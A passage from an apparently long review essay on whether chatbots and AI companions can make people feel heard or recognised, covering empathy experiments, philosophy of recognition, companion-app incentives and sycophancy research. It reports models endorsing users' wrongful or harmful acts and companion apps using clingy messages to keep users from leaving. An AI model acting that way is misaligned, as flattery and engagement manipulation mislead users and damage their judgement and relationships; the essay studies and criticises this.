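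Wenger and colleagues asked people how much effort seemed to have gone into each reply, because a recipient may take effort as a sign that she matters to the person replying. People felt more heard when they saw more effort, and this link was stronger for human replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a rise of 1.09 points in feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. But people thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so a long and careful answer looks like a sign of care even when it was generated in seconds. They may have been judging how much work the reply would have taken a person.

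### Why a warm reply feels like understanding

Research on close relationships may explain this. When people reveal something about themselves, they feel closer to a listener who seems responsive, meaning understanding and caring.

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) tested whether the same process works with a chatbot. In the first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had either given a few lines of instructions to be warm or factual, or left on its default setting. People felt closest to the warm version and thought it the most empathic. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the warm version also gave people a greater sense of belonging, while the default version did about as well as the factual one.

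The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied whether the chatbot asked small-talk or personal questions. Personal questions led people to reveal more. Those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. The type of question affected closeness only through these steps. The researchers assigned the questions and the chatbot's style at random, but they only measured how much people revealed and how responsive the chatbot seemed. Someone who was enjoying the conversation might have scored high on all of these measures, so the order of the later steps is less certain than the effect of warmth.

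Dolan adds that people are more likely to want to use a chatbot again if it validates their feelings. A company that tunes its chatbot for return visits may therefore make it warm without intending to.

The personal questions came from the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly intimate questions. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to compare AI with human partners. In the study, 492 students in Germany exchanged written answers with a partner and rated their closeness by picking one of nine pictures of two circles, each pair overlapping more than the last.

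The partner's answers were all prepared beforehand, some by six people in a laboratory and the rest by PaLM 2, an old Google model, writing as six invented students. When participants believed that their partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48) than to the real people (3.85). With small talk, the humans scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, perhaps because people tend to be careful about what they tell a stranger, whereas PaLM 2's memories were invented. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers contained more of these words.

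Being told that their partner was AI made participants feel less close to it. Averaged over human and AI partners, closeness was 4.17 among participants who believed they were talking to a human and 3.72 among those who believed they were talking to AI. The second group also wrote less, about 182 words in total compared with 198, so people may get less from a chatbot partly because they put less into the conversation. Even so, their closeness to their partner rose by about one picture over the conversation. The advantage of the AI's answers nearly disappeared when they were labelled as AI, but the data are too noisy to establish that the label removed it.

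Kleinert and colleagues gave participants a partner whose answers were fixed and deliberately never referred to what the participants had written. Participants still grew closer to the partner, so intimate talk can make people feel close to a partner who has taken in nothing about them. The study did not measure perceived responsiveness, so it is unclear whether participants felt that someone was listening.

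### Low expectations and less fear

Some people may prefer a chatbot because they think it has little inner life. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports a pilot survey of 199 people in which Americans expected far less empathy from AI than from humans (2.69 against 6.41 on a seven-point scale). They also thought AI much less capable of judging them harshly (3.76 against 6.20).

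The researchers then had 600 people imagine arriving late for work, listen to a recording of a rude supervisor, and hear the same recorded words of comfort, attributed to either "a coworker" or "an AI system". Those who thought the comfort came from AI worried less about what the comforter thought of them, and felt less anxious and stressed. The results were the same in a larger experiment where the human was a stranger on a support hotline.

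This relief has a drawback for anyone who wants esteem, because esteem has to come from someone she accepts as a relevant judge. If a chatbot's criticism wouldn't trouble her, its praise probably shouldn't mean much to her either. The drawback matters less to someone who wants comfort after a bad day.

A chatbot can also exceed people's expectations more easily when they expect little empathy from it. In a later study, 499 people talked with the same chatbot about an unpleasant encounter from their own lives. The researchers described it either as AI or as a trained hotline worker. Participants rated its empathy from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". The supposed AI scored 72 and the supposed human 65. This is consistent with Rubin and colleagues' findings, because a reply can exceed a low expectation and still seem less empathetic than one from a human.

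They also found that, among 294 people who talked to the chatbot, those told it was AI rated this kind of support as more effective than those told it was a hotline worker (3.00 against 2.59). This result is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Perhaps people expect more from a hotline worker than from the fellow participants named as the source of replies in Rubin and colleagues' first study. Some may also have suspected that their hotline worker was a chatbot.

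When Raveendhran and Foulk used real people as the human supporters, the chatbot's overall advantage disappeared. In one study, 448 participants exchanged a single message with a person or a chatbot. Those who got the chatbot feared judgement less, but afterwards they were no less anxious, stressed or upset than those who got a person. In another, 401 participants had a full conversation and judged AI and human support equally effective. Lower fear of judgement was still statistically linked to better mood, and people whose expectations were exceeded tended to rate the support as more effective. If these links are causal, something else about the chatbot must have offset the benefit.

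### Compared with whom?

The humans in these experiments were mostly untrained strangers writing a few sentences to someone they would never meet. When Wenger and colleagues used better human replies in their third study, the AI's lead fell to about a quarter of its size in the second. The AI's replies also didn't consistently feel more authentic than those human replies or make people feel more connected to the responder.

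Training alone may not close the gap between people and AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that raters judged AI's responses more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each one. The raters were onlookers, though, and were not seeking comfort themselves. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports that onlookers who read therapy transcripts rated AI's higher when the source was hidden, but rated the human ones much higher once they knew the source.

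People may also seem more empathic than chatbots in longer exchanges. *The Illusion of Empathy*, an analysis of 155 whole conversations, found that people rated chatbots as better conversationalists than humans but less empathic. One excellent paragraph of sympathy from a chatbot might become wearing if a similar one follows every message.

None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a participant's own friend. The coworker in the recorded scene was imaginary. A friend who has met the sister knows that she always picks fights before Christmas, and has given up part of an evening to listen. The friend's reply might get a lower score as a piece of writing and still help the woman more.

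Also, nearly all the results are ratings that people gave right after reading, so they don't show whether the woman rang her sister, slept better or felt less lonely a month later.

### Does the discount wear off?

The AI label may matter less with time. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, people who already felt positive about AI penalised it less. Wakslak wondered whether attitudes would improve as people became familiar with AI, and Raveendhran and Foulk expect the gap between human and AI support to narrow as people gain experience of both.

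But familiarity could also reduce chatbots' advantage, because someone who has come to expect empathy from a chatbot will no longer be pleasantly surprised by it. In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell over the four weeks. There is also no sign yet that the public as a whole has stopped caring about the AI label. Zhao's replication used a newer model and found a somewhat larger penalty for the label than the original study did, but its participants were also older, which makes the two hard to compare.

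The average penalty may be a poor guide to the people who use AI companions most. The experiments recruited students and the general public, many of whom would never talk to a chatbot about a quarrel. People who do so every night presumably don't much mind that a chatbot is answering, or have nobody else to talk to.

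## Can a chatbot recognise a person, or only seem to?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may feel understood and not much mind what is answering. Whether anything has recognised her is a separate question, which rating scales can't answer because they measure only the feeling. Most philosophers who have written about it think that nothing has, and their case comes down to four steps:

1. To recognise a person, someone must be able to judge her and able to withhold the verdict.
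2. The verdict counts for her only if she grants the judge the standing to give it.
3. Current chatbots cannot judge anyone, so they lack that standing.
4. A chatbot can therefore make her feel recognised without recognising her.

This argument depends on mutuality, because each side has to treat the other as someone whose view counts. The idea is older than Hegel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fichte thought people must grant others the same sphere of freedom they claim for themselves, but only if those others reciprocate.

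### Judging and withholding

The first step fits esteem well. If the man with the table shows it to a carpenter, he wants one who would tell him if the joints were bad. A chatbot that flatters everyone would fail him, but a developer could train one to judge furniture harshly and give some tables low marks. So the sceptic must also want the judge to give a low mark because he thinks the table is bad. Whether a chatbot thinks anything is a question for the third step.

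Love fits less well, because a mother cannot simply decide to stop loving her newborn and nobody thinks less of her love for that. In Honneth's account, what matters is that she is independent and has a life of her own to go back to.

Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, uses a similar case to defend chatbots. Chatbots have to respond whenever a user writes, and critics may say that an exchange is not reciprocal if one side cannot decline. Banks replies that many people, including children, also cannot decline or leave because of differences in power, and that their relationships are still social. This is true, but a child who can't leave home can still sulk, and parents can tell a spontaneous hug from one they asked for.

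The first step should therefore require only that a recogniser's regard not simply follow from the other person's wish to have it. She need not be able to withhold love at will. A companion tuned to please fails even this weaker test, though a chatbot tuned differently might pass it.

### Whose verdict counts

In the second step of Ikäheimo's formula, B has to accept A as a relevant judge. Users accept chatbots as judges quite readily, so this step alone does not rule chatbots out. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that users should not accept chatbots as judges.

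The argument builds on an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you can tell him to move without persuading him that the world would contain less pain if he did, because you have the authority to demand it. In making the demand, you treat him as someone who can understand it and answer for himself, and he has the same authority over you. Darwall calls this authority second-personal. Someone who grants this authority to a party that cannot grant it back has, in effect, submitted to that party.

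Van der Rijt and colleagues compare chatbots to Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, the emperor Caligula wanted to make a consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's opinions would be humiliated, because they would be acknowledging claims from an animal that could never acknowledge theirs. On this view, a chatbot cannot return respect either, though it convincingly appears to, so treating it as an equal is a failure of self-respect.

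How serious the failure is depends on the use. Asking a chatbot for a weather forecast is harmless. Asking it to rearrange one's week without neglecting one's family is riskier, because the request presupposes that the chatbot has some moral sense of what neglect is. Companions are the worst case because companies offer them for people to treat as friends and partners. Van der Rijt and colleagues hold that this remains so even if a companion benefits its user, because putting one's interests above one's dignity is itself a typical example of lacking self-respect.

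That conclusion is harsh to tell a lonely person, and in most cases it doesn't seem to follow. People can ask for advice without granting authority, just as a reader can follow a self-help book without supposing that it may demand anything of her. Companions also appeal to people partly because they demand so little. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that many users are probably engaged in make-believe, but they answer that companies do not always present companions that way. They add that even users who know better can forget they are pretending, because human-like cues are hard to resist.

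The goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives this answer some support. Many participants remained polite when a chatbot tried to keep them from leaving, as though they owed the program an explanation. This is the one-sided deference that the argument describes, though the blame surely belongs to the companies whose apps produce these messages rather than to polite users.

### What a chatbot lacks

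Van der Rijt and colleagues' argument depends most on its third step, which relies on what they call by far the dominant view: that current language models are not conscious, have no beliefs or desires and feel nothing. So nobody is sorry when a model produces the words "I'm sorry", and an apology has to be sincere to be worth anything. Suppose a railway's chatbot refunds a passenger for a ruined journey and adds a sentence of regret. A human on the helpdesk might have given her the same refund while reciting company policy in a monotone, so she has lost no money or courtesy by getting the chatbot. But the human could have seen that the company had wronged her, as some helpdesk workers do.

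In *Digital loneliness*, Jacobs (2024) treats loneliness as a symptom of disturbed recognition, in which others have overlooked, rejected or used the lonely person. Jacobs argues that an AI companion cannot repair this because it is not a subject and so cannot take part in mutual recognition. It gives the user a perfect illusion of being recognised, but she is really talking to herself, and her loneliness continues in digital form.

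Jacobs uses "loneliness" more broadly than psychologists do, so someone who is content with a companion may still be "objectively" lonely because no one has included her in anything. It would be clearer to say that she is unrecognised and doesn't feel it. Whether companions leave people feeling lonelier is a question for experiments. Jacobs concedes that some people find a companion so fulfilling that they no longer feel alone, and that a companion might also help temporarily, as a cast does for a broken bone, if it leads back to other people. Jacobs's model is Pokémon Go, which got people outside to play with others, including some who had been withdrawn for years.

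Jacobs also concedes that robot consciousness is, for now, a matter of belief. Banks argues that nobody can inspect another mind, so it is unfair to demand proof from machines alone. But people have better evidence about each other's minds than about a chatbot's. They share a biology, and a friend did not learn to say "I care about you" by being trained to continue human text. A chatbot's "I care about you" is weak evidence of caring, because its training would produce the sentence whether or not it cared.

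Lott and Hasselberger (2025) agree in *With Friends Like These* that software can't love anyone, but they think it matters just as much that nobody can be a friend to software. In their view, friends care about each other's good for its own sake, know and welcome this mutual care, and share some part of their lives. Lott and Hasselberger contrast friends with a heartless vet, who treats animals superbly for the money and would harm them if that paid better.

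Caring about something for its own sake makes sense only if it has a good of its own. An oil change is good for a car only because people want cars to run, whereas eating cacti is good for a camel whatever anyone wants from camels. Lott and Hasselberger argue that chatbots are like cars in this respect. To answer the objection that users love the character and not the code, they imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a man in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the program would be broken and the character would be no better off, because it too exists for its users' purposes.

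Some writers defend friendship with machines. Kate Darling, a roboticist, compares robots to pets, which people love without being loved equally in return. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, proposes a one-way "e-friendship" of affection and loyalty towards a particular robot. Lott and Hasselberger reply that people can also feel affection for an old car, but that a dog, unlike a car, can fare well or badly in its own right.

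The argument covers something that ratings of a chatbot's replies don't measure. The woman can do nothing for her chatbot, and giving support may matter to people as much as getting it. But being made for a purpose can't by itself rule chatbots out, because people breed dogs for company, and Lott and Hasselberger accept such dogs as possible friends because they are living beings. So the argument rests on the claim that current software has no interests. Lott and Hasselberger leave open whether only living things can have a good of their own, and they confine their conclusion to existing systems. A machine that could suffer would presumably have interests even if a company had built it to sell. The argument also concerns friendship, which is closest to Honneth's love, but a teacher can esteem a pupil without being her friend.

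Ikäheimo argues in *Robots and recognition* that recognition between subjects is fundamental to having a mind of the kind people know and expect. If he is right, the questions of whether a machine has a mind and whether it recognises anyone have to be answered together. He allows that a robot might still be a proper object of recognition in some other, perhaps trivial, sense.

### Thinner kinds of recognition

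A defender of chatbots can accept much of this and still say that the sceptics ask too much. *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (Brinck and Balkenius, 2018) offers a deliberately minimal account of recognition for robots that work beside people. When a person and a robot carry a sofa together, for example, each identifies the other from movement and gaze, then confirms it with a greeting or a slight change of course. Recognition becomes mutual when one shows that the other can influence what it does. They then take turns leading and following. They are equals only functionally, for this task and in this place, and the robot needs no feelings or moral views.

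A chatbot meets some of these conditions, since it takes turns and adapts to what the user writes, although the account is about bodies that face each other. But the account describes roughly the recognition that two strangers give each other in a doorway, and the woman who quarrelled with her sister wanted more. Brinck and Balkenius would not want a robot to offer her more, because they argue that when robots display emotion to win people's attachment, they misrecognise those people in all three of Honneth's ways. Such robots, they argue, offer a relationship of feeling deceptively, play with people's feelings while denying them equal standing, and put them in a degrading position. Brinck and Balkenius blame the people behind the design for this misrecognition.

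Laitinen (2016), in *Robots and Human Sociality*, is more hopeful. He thinks the choice between full persons and mere things is too coarse for social robots. Treating a robot entirely as a person would be a mistake, but people can find its responses rewarding without being deceived. A robot's feedback combines an objective report, like a measuring instrument's, with a simulation of recognition. If a program tells the man that his joints are tight to half a millimetre, he has learned something true about his skill and is entitled to think better of himself for it.

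Laitinen adds that a robot can send a real message of recognition without being a recogniser. This makes sense if there is a person behind the message. When a letter tells a refugee that she has the right to stay, a state and its officials recognise her through it. A chatbot could carry recognition in the same way if its builders meant to treat users as equals, for instance by having it tell them plainly what it is. The builders would then be showing users respect, but not esteem or love for any particular user, because they don't know her.

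Banks mainly objects to the word "parasocial", which Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for the intimacy that audiences feel with performers who cannot answer them. Cambridge Dictionary chose it as word of the year for 2025, and its definition now includes bonds with AI. Banks argues that the word doesn't fit chatbots, because a chatbot does answer, each turn depends on the one before, and the relationship can develop. Banks also thinks the word does harm, because people hear it as "unreal" and use it to belittle those who value such relationships.

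Banks is right that the woman's exchange with the chatbot is reciprocal, since whatever she types changes its next sentence, while a viewer cannot change a newsreader's. But Banks defines reciprocity as an exchange in which each side's moves depend on the other's, and purposely leaves out understanding and obligation. By that definition, a chess program also reciprocates. The argument shows that the interaction is real but leaves open whether it involves any recognition.

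### The person or the profile

Sceptics can make their case without settling what consciousness is, by asking what a chatbot's reply depends on. Suppose two women send a companion app exactly the same messages, at the same hours and with the same pauses. One has quarrelled with her sister, and the other is a novelist trying out a scene. An app tuned for engagement will treat them alike, because its replies depend only on a record of each woman's behaviour and a learned rule about what keeps people with such a record talking. This recognition is manufactured, because the replies are worded like recognition although nobody has formed any idea of who either woman is.

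Researchers could check this without seeing the app's code by running matched accounts and comparing many replies from each, since chatbots vary their wording at random. They would also have to assume that small differences between the accounts do not cause large differences in the replies.

If two women sent a chatbot the same messages, it might give them identical replies. A friend who knew them only by letter would also treat them alike, so identical replies don't prove that the chatbot recognises neither of them. A better test would be a case where helping the user conflicts with keeping her on the app. If an app urged a woman to ring her sister when a call would help, and lost an hour of her time as a result, it would be serving her interests rather than just engagement. Even this wouldn't show that there was anyone there to recognise her.

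A bolder claim, still conjecture, is that long use of such systems weakens people's own ability to recognise others, and that communities suffer if enough people participate less in community life. To test this, researchers would first need to calibrate a measure of this ability, then use it to follow the same users over time and to run a randomised trial.

### Three hard cases

Suppose half of all home-made tables are good. If a carpenter praises 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad, the carpenter's praise raises the chance that a table is good from 50% to 75%. If a chatbot praises 98% of the good ones and 92% of the bad, its praise raises that chance only to about 52%. A more discriminating chatbot would give the useful sort of feedback that Laitinen describes, but its praise still wouldn't mean that anyone admired the table.

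Esteem loses its value when it is given to everyone, but respect doesn't, because people owe it to everyone. A judge who treats every defendant as an equal doesn't make that respect less meaningful. With love, the problem is a chatbot's claim that the user is special to it. A mother can love four children, but when users said goodbye, companion apps produced lines such as "I exist solely for you", which can hardly be true of a product with a great many users.

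A second case is a moderator on a support forum who answers the woman's post by pasting in a reply from ChatGPT. In *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) draw a useful distinction between three kinds of care for old people. In robot-based care, the robot deals with the person directly; in robot-assisted care, it helps a nurse who is present; and in teleoperated care, a nurse works through it from elsewhere. They think robot-based care cannot give real recognition and amounts to neglect on its own, though this matters less if people have plenty of other human contact. They consider teleoperated care better, and describe a pilot in which nurses examined older people through a robot fitted with a stethoscope and the patients felt as if the nurse were there.

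In the forum reply, the machine composes the message and the human delivers it, which is the reverse of teleoperation. Whether the woman has been recognised depends on what the moderator did before pasting. If he read her post, saw which remark had hurt her and picked a draft that answered it, he recognised her, much as someone recognises a friend by spending half an hour choosing a card with a printed verse. If he pasted the draft without reading her post, he did not recognise her, and that may be worse than a reply from a chatbot alone, because he could have paid attention to her and ignored her instead. She cannot tell from the wording whether he read her post, which may be partly why the mere involvement of AI lowered ratings of empathy in the experiment on medical advice.

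In the third case, the woman uses an app as a diary that replies. She writes about the quarrel, the app asks what she had hoped to hear, and she realises that for years she has wanted an apology for something else. Jacobs's charge that users are talking to themselves is a weaker objection here, because people keep diaries to do exactly that. Nobody has recognised her, and she doesn't think anyone has, but she now knows better what she wants her sister to see.

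Van der Rijt and colleagues could probably accept this diary, since they don't object to a chatbot that works as an impersonal list of advice. They object when software writes as though it had views, as Microsoft's Copilot did when it was asked about family conflict and replied that it emphasised communication. A diary that writes "I'm proud of you" does the same, and more is at stake. Even a diary that never used the word "I" might have been trained by its company to end each entry with a question she would want to come back and answer.

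### No mind, or the wrong motive

That last worry applies whether or not the diary has a mind. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) develops it into a general criticism of companion apps. The paper borrows the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life but gets in the way of one. In Muldoon and Parke's version, lonely people turn to an app for closeness, and its maker earns more the longer they need it. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox. They exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT because their makers have different incentives.

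Muldoon and Parke argue that constant affirmation makes people more attached to a companion app, that the business behind it has all the control, and that its easy companionship may crowd out harder human relationships. Replika's maker, Luka, exercised that control in early 2023 when it removed erotic role-play. Some users experienced the change as a bereavement, and moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted suicide-prevention information. Muldoon and Parke also object to advertisements in which Luka appealed to lonely men and to people with childhood trauma. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising.

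Muldoon and Parke complain both that companies profit from users' loneliness and that an algorithm can't understand anybody. These complaints often appear together, but either can hold without the other. If the companion were a woman in a call centre, with a script and a bonus that depended on how long each caller stayed, she would have a mind, and she might like the caller and judge him fairly. The complaint about profit would still apply, because her employer would value his loneliness as a source of income and he couldn't tell which of her kind words she meant. Someone who runs a free chatbot on her own computer isn't being exploited, since no company gains when she comes back, but she still isn't being recognised by anyone.

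Therapists charge by the hour and hope that clients will return, and many of them care about their clients, so payment by itself is no objection. The heartless vet is at fault because he would harm the animals if it paid better. A companion company should therefore be judged by what it does when a user would be better off closing the app.

The complaint about profit also applies to people who can be held responsible. Laitinen and colleagues point out that the duty to make a clock tell the right time belongs to the clockmaker, not the clock. If a robot is not a moral agent, its makers, sellers, owners and users share responsibility with legislators for what it does to people. Although a program without a mind can't value anyone merely as a means, the people who decide what to reward it for can, and they could reward it for something else.

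This criticism applies to a product only if its maker puts return visits ahead of the user's good. Muldoon and Parke admit that the two goals can coincide up to a point, and for most companion apps the evidence that they diverge is still indirect.

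## What does constant validation do to people's judgement of themselves and others?

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister hung up on her, and now asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. It might reply that the sister's remark would have hurt anyone, that she was right to hang up, or that she owes her sister a call. The first two replies validate her, meaning they treat her feelings or actions as justified. The third does not, but from a friend it could still be recognition, because honest disagreement can be a form of respect.

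People can be validated without being recognised, as when a friend who stopped listening to them years ago still takes their side in every quarrel. People learn what they are like partly from other people's objections, and a chatbot that nearly always agrees with them raises few.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 language models and people endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear side. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. On 2,000 posts where other people had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts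 that included forging a former supervisor's signature.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of those three results, and it is in percentage points, so the gap is larger than it sounds. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that on the requests for advice even the least affirming model was 38 points above the human rate. The models endorsed most of the actions they judged, but the typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

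The 2,000 posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers vote on the replies. The researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the poster, so the human rate of endorsement is zero by design. Anyone who sometimes disagreed with the verdict would also score above zero, but would be unlikely to reach 51%.

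This baseline can show only that chatbots are more lenient than a particular crowd. The posters may not have been in the wrong, since readers heard one side of the story and judged it by the norms of an English-language, largely American forum. A friend might also have replied differently, because friends are often gentler than strangers on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid online raters, which addresses the concern about Reddit's norms but not the concerns about one-sided stories and how friends would reply.

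### Saving face

Earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A chatbot can also flatter someone who has said nothing false. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy and defines it as excessively preserving the user's "face". Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others.

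*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, includes the case of someone who looked for a bin in a park, found none and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. A Reddit reader said this was wrong, because visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, and bins attract vermin. GPT-4o's response was that it was not wrong. The response described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

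The ELEPHANT benchmark measures four kinds of social sycophancy, and GPT-4o's reply shows two of them. It validates the person by praising their intention, and it accepts their framing that the problem is the missing bins. It doesn't show the third kind, indirectness, which means hedging where clear guidance is needed, because its verdict is clear. The fourth kind, moral sycophancy, means siding with whoever is asking, so testing for it requires an account from the other side. If a park keeper complained about the bags and the model told both the keeper and the visitor that they had done nothing wrong, it would count as morally sycophantic.

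For the first three kinds, GPT-4o marks each reply as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not. A model's score is its average minus the human average on the same questions. On requests for advice, for example, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, for a score of 0.50. The score for moral sycophancy is the share of conflicts in which a model tells both sides they are not in the wrong, and the models averaged 48%.

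The test for moral sycophancy is the most convincing of the four because it doesn't require the crowd's judgement to be right. A judge with any consistent set of values should usually find against one side or the other. One weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the wrongdoers' versions, which may leave out what made the act wrong.

The newest results come from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In April and May 2026 they ran the test on four models, through both the connection that software developers use and the public apps. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies through the developers' connection, then in the app.

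| | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 96% → 96% | 82% → 93% | 74% → 89% | 89% → 90% |
| Indirectness | 75% → 92% | 33% → 64% | 39% → 61% | 40% → 46% |
| Accepting the framing | 63% → 93% | 45% → 60% | 63% → 59% | 62% → 63% |
| Siding with both parties | 20% → 45% | 22% → 38% | 11% → 21% | 82% → 43% |

The apps were mostly more sycophantic than the same models used through the API, the connection provided for developers. Nearly all earlier studies used the API, so they may have understated how sycophantic the models are with ordinary users. Klem and Peters suspect that the difference comes from hidden instructions that companies add to make their apps warm, but they could not test this. DeepSeek was an exception. Its app sided with both parties much less often than the model did through the API, and nobody has a good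 explanation for this.

The figures in the first three rows are probably too high. Two people each marked 100 of the replies and counted 31 and 36 that accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o counted 53. The last row doesn't depend on this kind of marking. It suggests that newer models have not clearly improved, at least when used through the developer interface (API). The share was 22% for GPT-5 in the 2025 tests and 20% for ChatGPT-5.3, while Claude's rose from 15% to 22%.

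Anthropic has also studied real conversations. It took a sample of Claude's conversations from March and April 2026 and used a program to pick out those in which people asked for personal guidance. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, quotes Anthropic's finding that 9% of these conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates are far below ELEPHANT's, partly because most people asking for guidance have done nothing wrong, and partly because Anthropic's program checked for things like giving way under pressure and excessive praise, rather than comforting words. A one-sided answer about a relationship can also affect someone who is not in the conversation.

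### After one conversation

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, in the position of someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got endorsing replies with those who got critical ones.

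| | Imagined conflict, varied style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

On the seven-point scales, the people who discussed their own conflicts with the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people had settled views about a quarrel they had lived through. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

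People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and often called it "objective" or "fair", even though its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who reads a calm restatement of only her own side of a quarrel may easily mistake it for a neutral summary.

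People trusted the reply less when they were told an AI had written it, as in the experiments on feeling heard, but it didn't influence them any less. The woman might discount sympathy because it came from a chatbot and still end up more certain that her sister was to blame.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people in the researchers' tests often read neutral replies as mild agreement. So the results can't separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one that gave several points of view. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had discussed a conflict with the agreeing chatbot didn't blame the other person more afterwards, and were no worse at seeing that person's perspective.

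Much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism making people reconsider. This isn't certain, because the two teams asked different questions, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. Even if it is true, an agreeing chatbot could still do harm by replacing a conversation in which someone would have objected.

### A self-image over months

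A single conversation is unlikely to change how someone sees herself, but philosophers have considered what years of conversations might do. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Leuenberger starts, as Taylor does, from the idea that a person's self-image depends partly on how others respond to her, and asks what happens when an AI companion is responding. The essay summarises a longer article, *Who Am I When You're a Bot* (2026).

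Leuenberger sees opportunities in AI companions. A companion keeps the conversation on the user and doesn't tire of repetition, so it can prompt her to examine herself, including things she would be embarrassed to tell a person or that a person would find hard to hear. Its agreement may give her confidence. She can also use role play to try out sides of herself, or an idealised version of herself, without anyone judging her or getting hurt.

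The risks come largely from the same features. If a user is cruel to a companion and it does not object or defend itself, he may not notice his cruelty, or may decide that it is acceptable. He may also get used to relationships that require no empathy or compromise. Another risk comes from other people. If they mock his attachment to a companion, part of who he is goes unacknowledged or becomes a source of shame.

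Leuenberger says a companion can help people uncover self-deception but is badly placed to correct it. Both can be true because the companion relies on what the user tells it. If the woman writes on Monday that she never loses her temper and on Thursday that she hung up on her sister, a companion with a memory could point out the contradiction. If she never mentions what she said just before the sister's remark, the companion has no way to find out, whereas a friend might hear about it from the sister. Making a companion less agreeable, which Leuenberger recommends as an option for users, would help it point out contradictions but would not tell it what she left out.

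Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, are more worried about prediction. They see the self as something people keep forming through their dealings with others, so a person's wants are never quite fixed. A system that predicts someone's wants could hold her to the ones she already has. Or, if its makers had tuned it for engagement, it could learn which new wants would keep her talking and encourage those. Suppose the woman once told a companion that she was the difficult one in the family. The companion might keep bringing this up for years because she always responds, long after her relatives had stopped thinking so.

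Schiller and colleagues also defend shame, within limits. They accept that it can be crippling and that people need somewhere to talk without fear of judgement. But they follow Jean-Paul Sartre in holding that a person comes to understand herself as someone who acts in the world partly by being seen from outside. An AI companion has no position of its own to see her from, and it answers from within her perspective. This is a reason to value disagreement even when the other person is mistaken.

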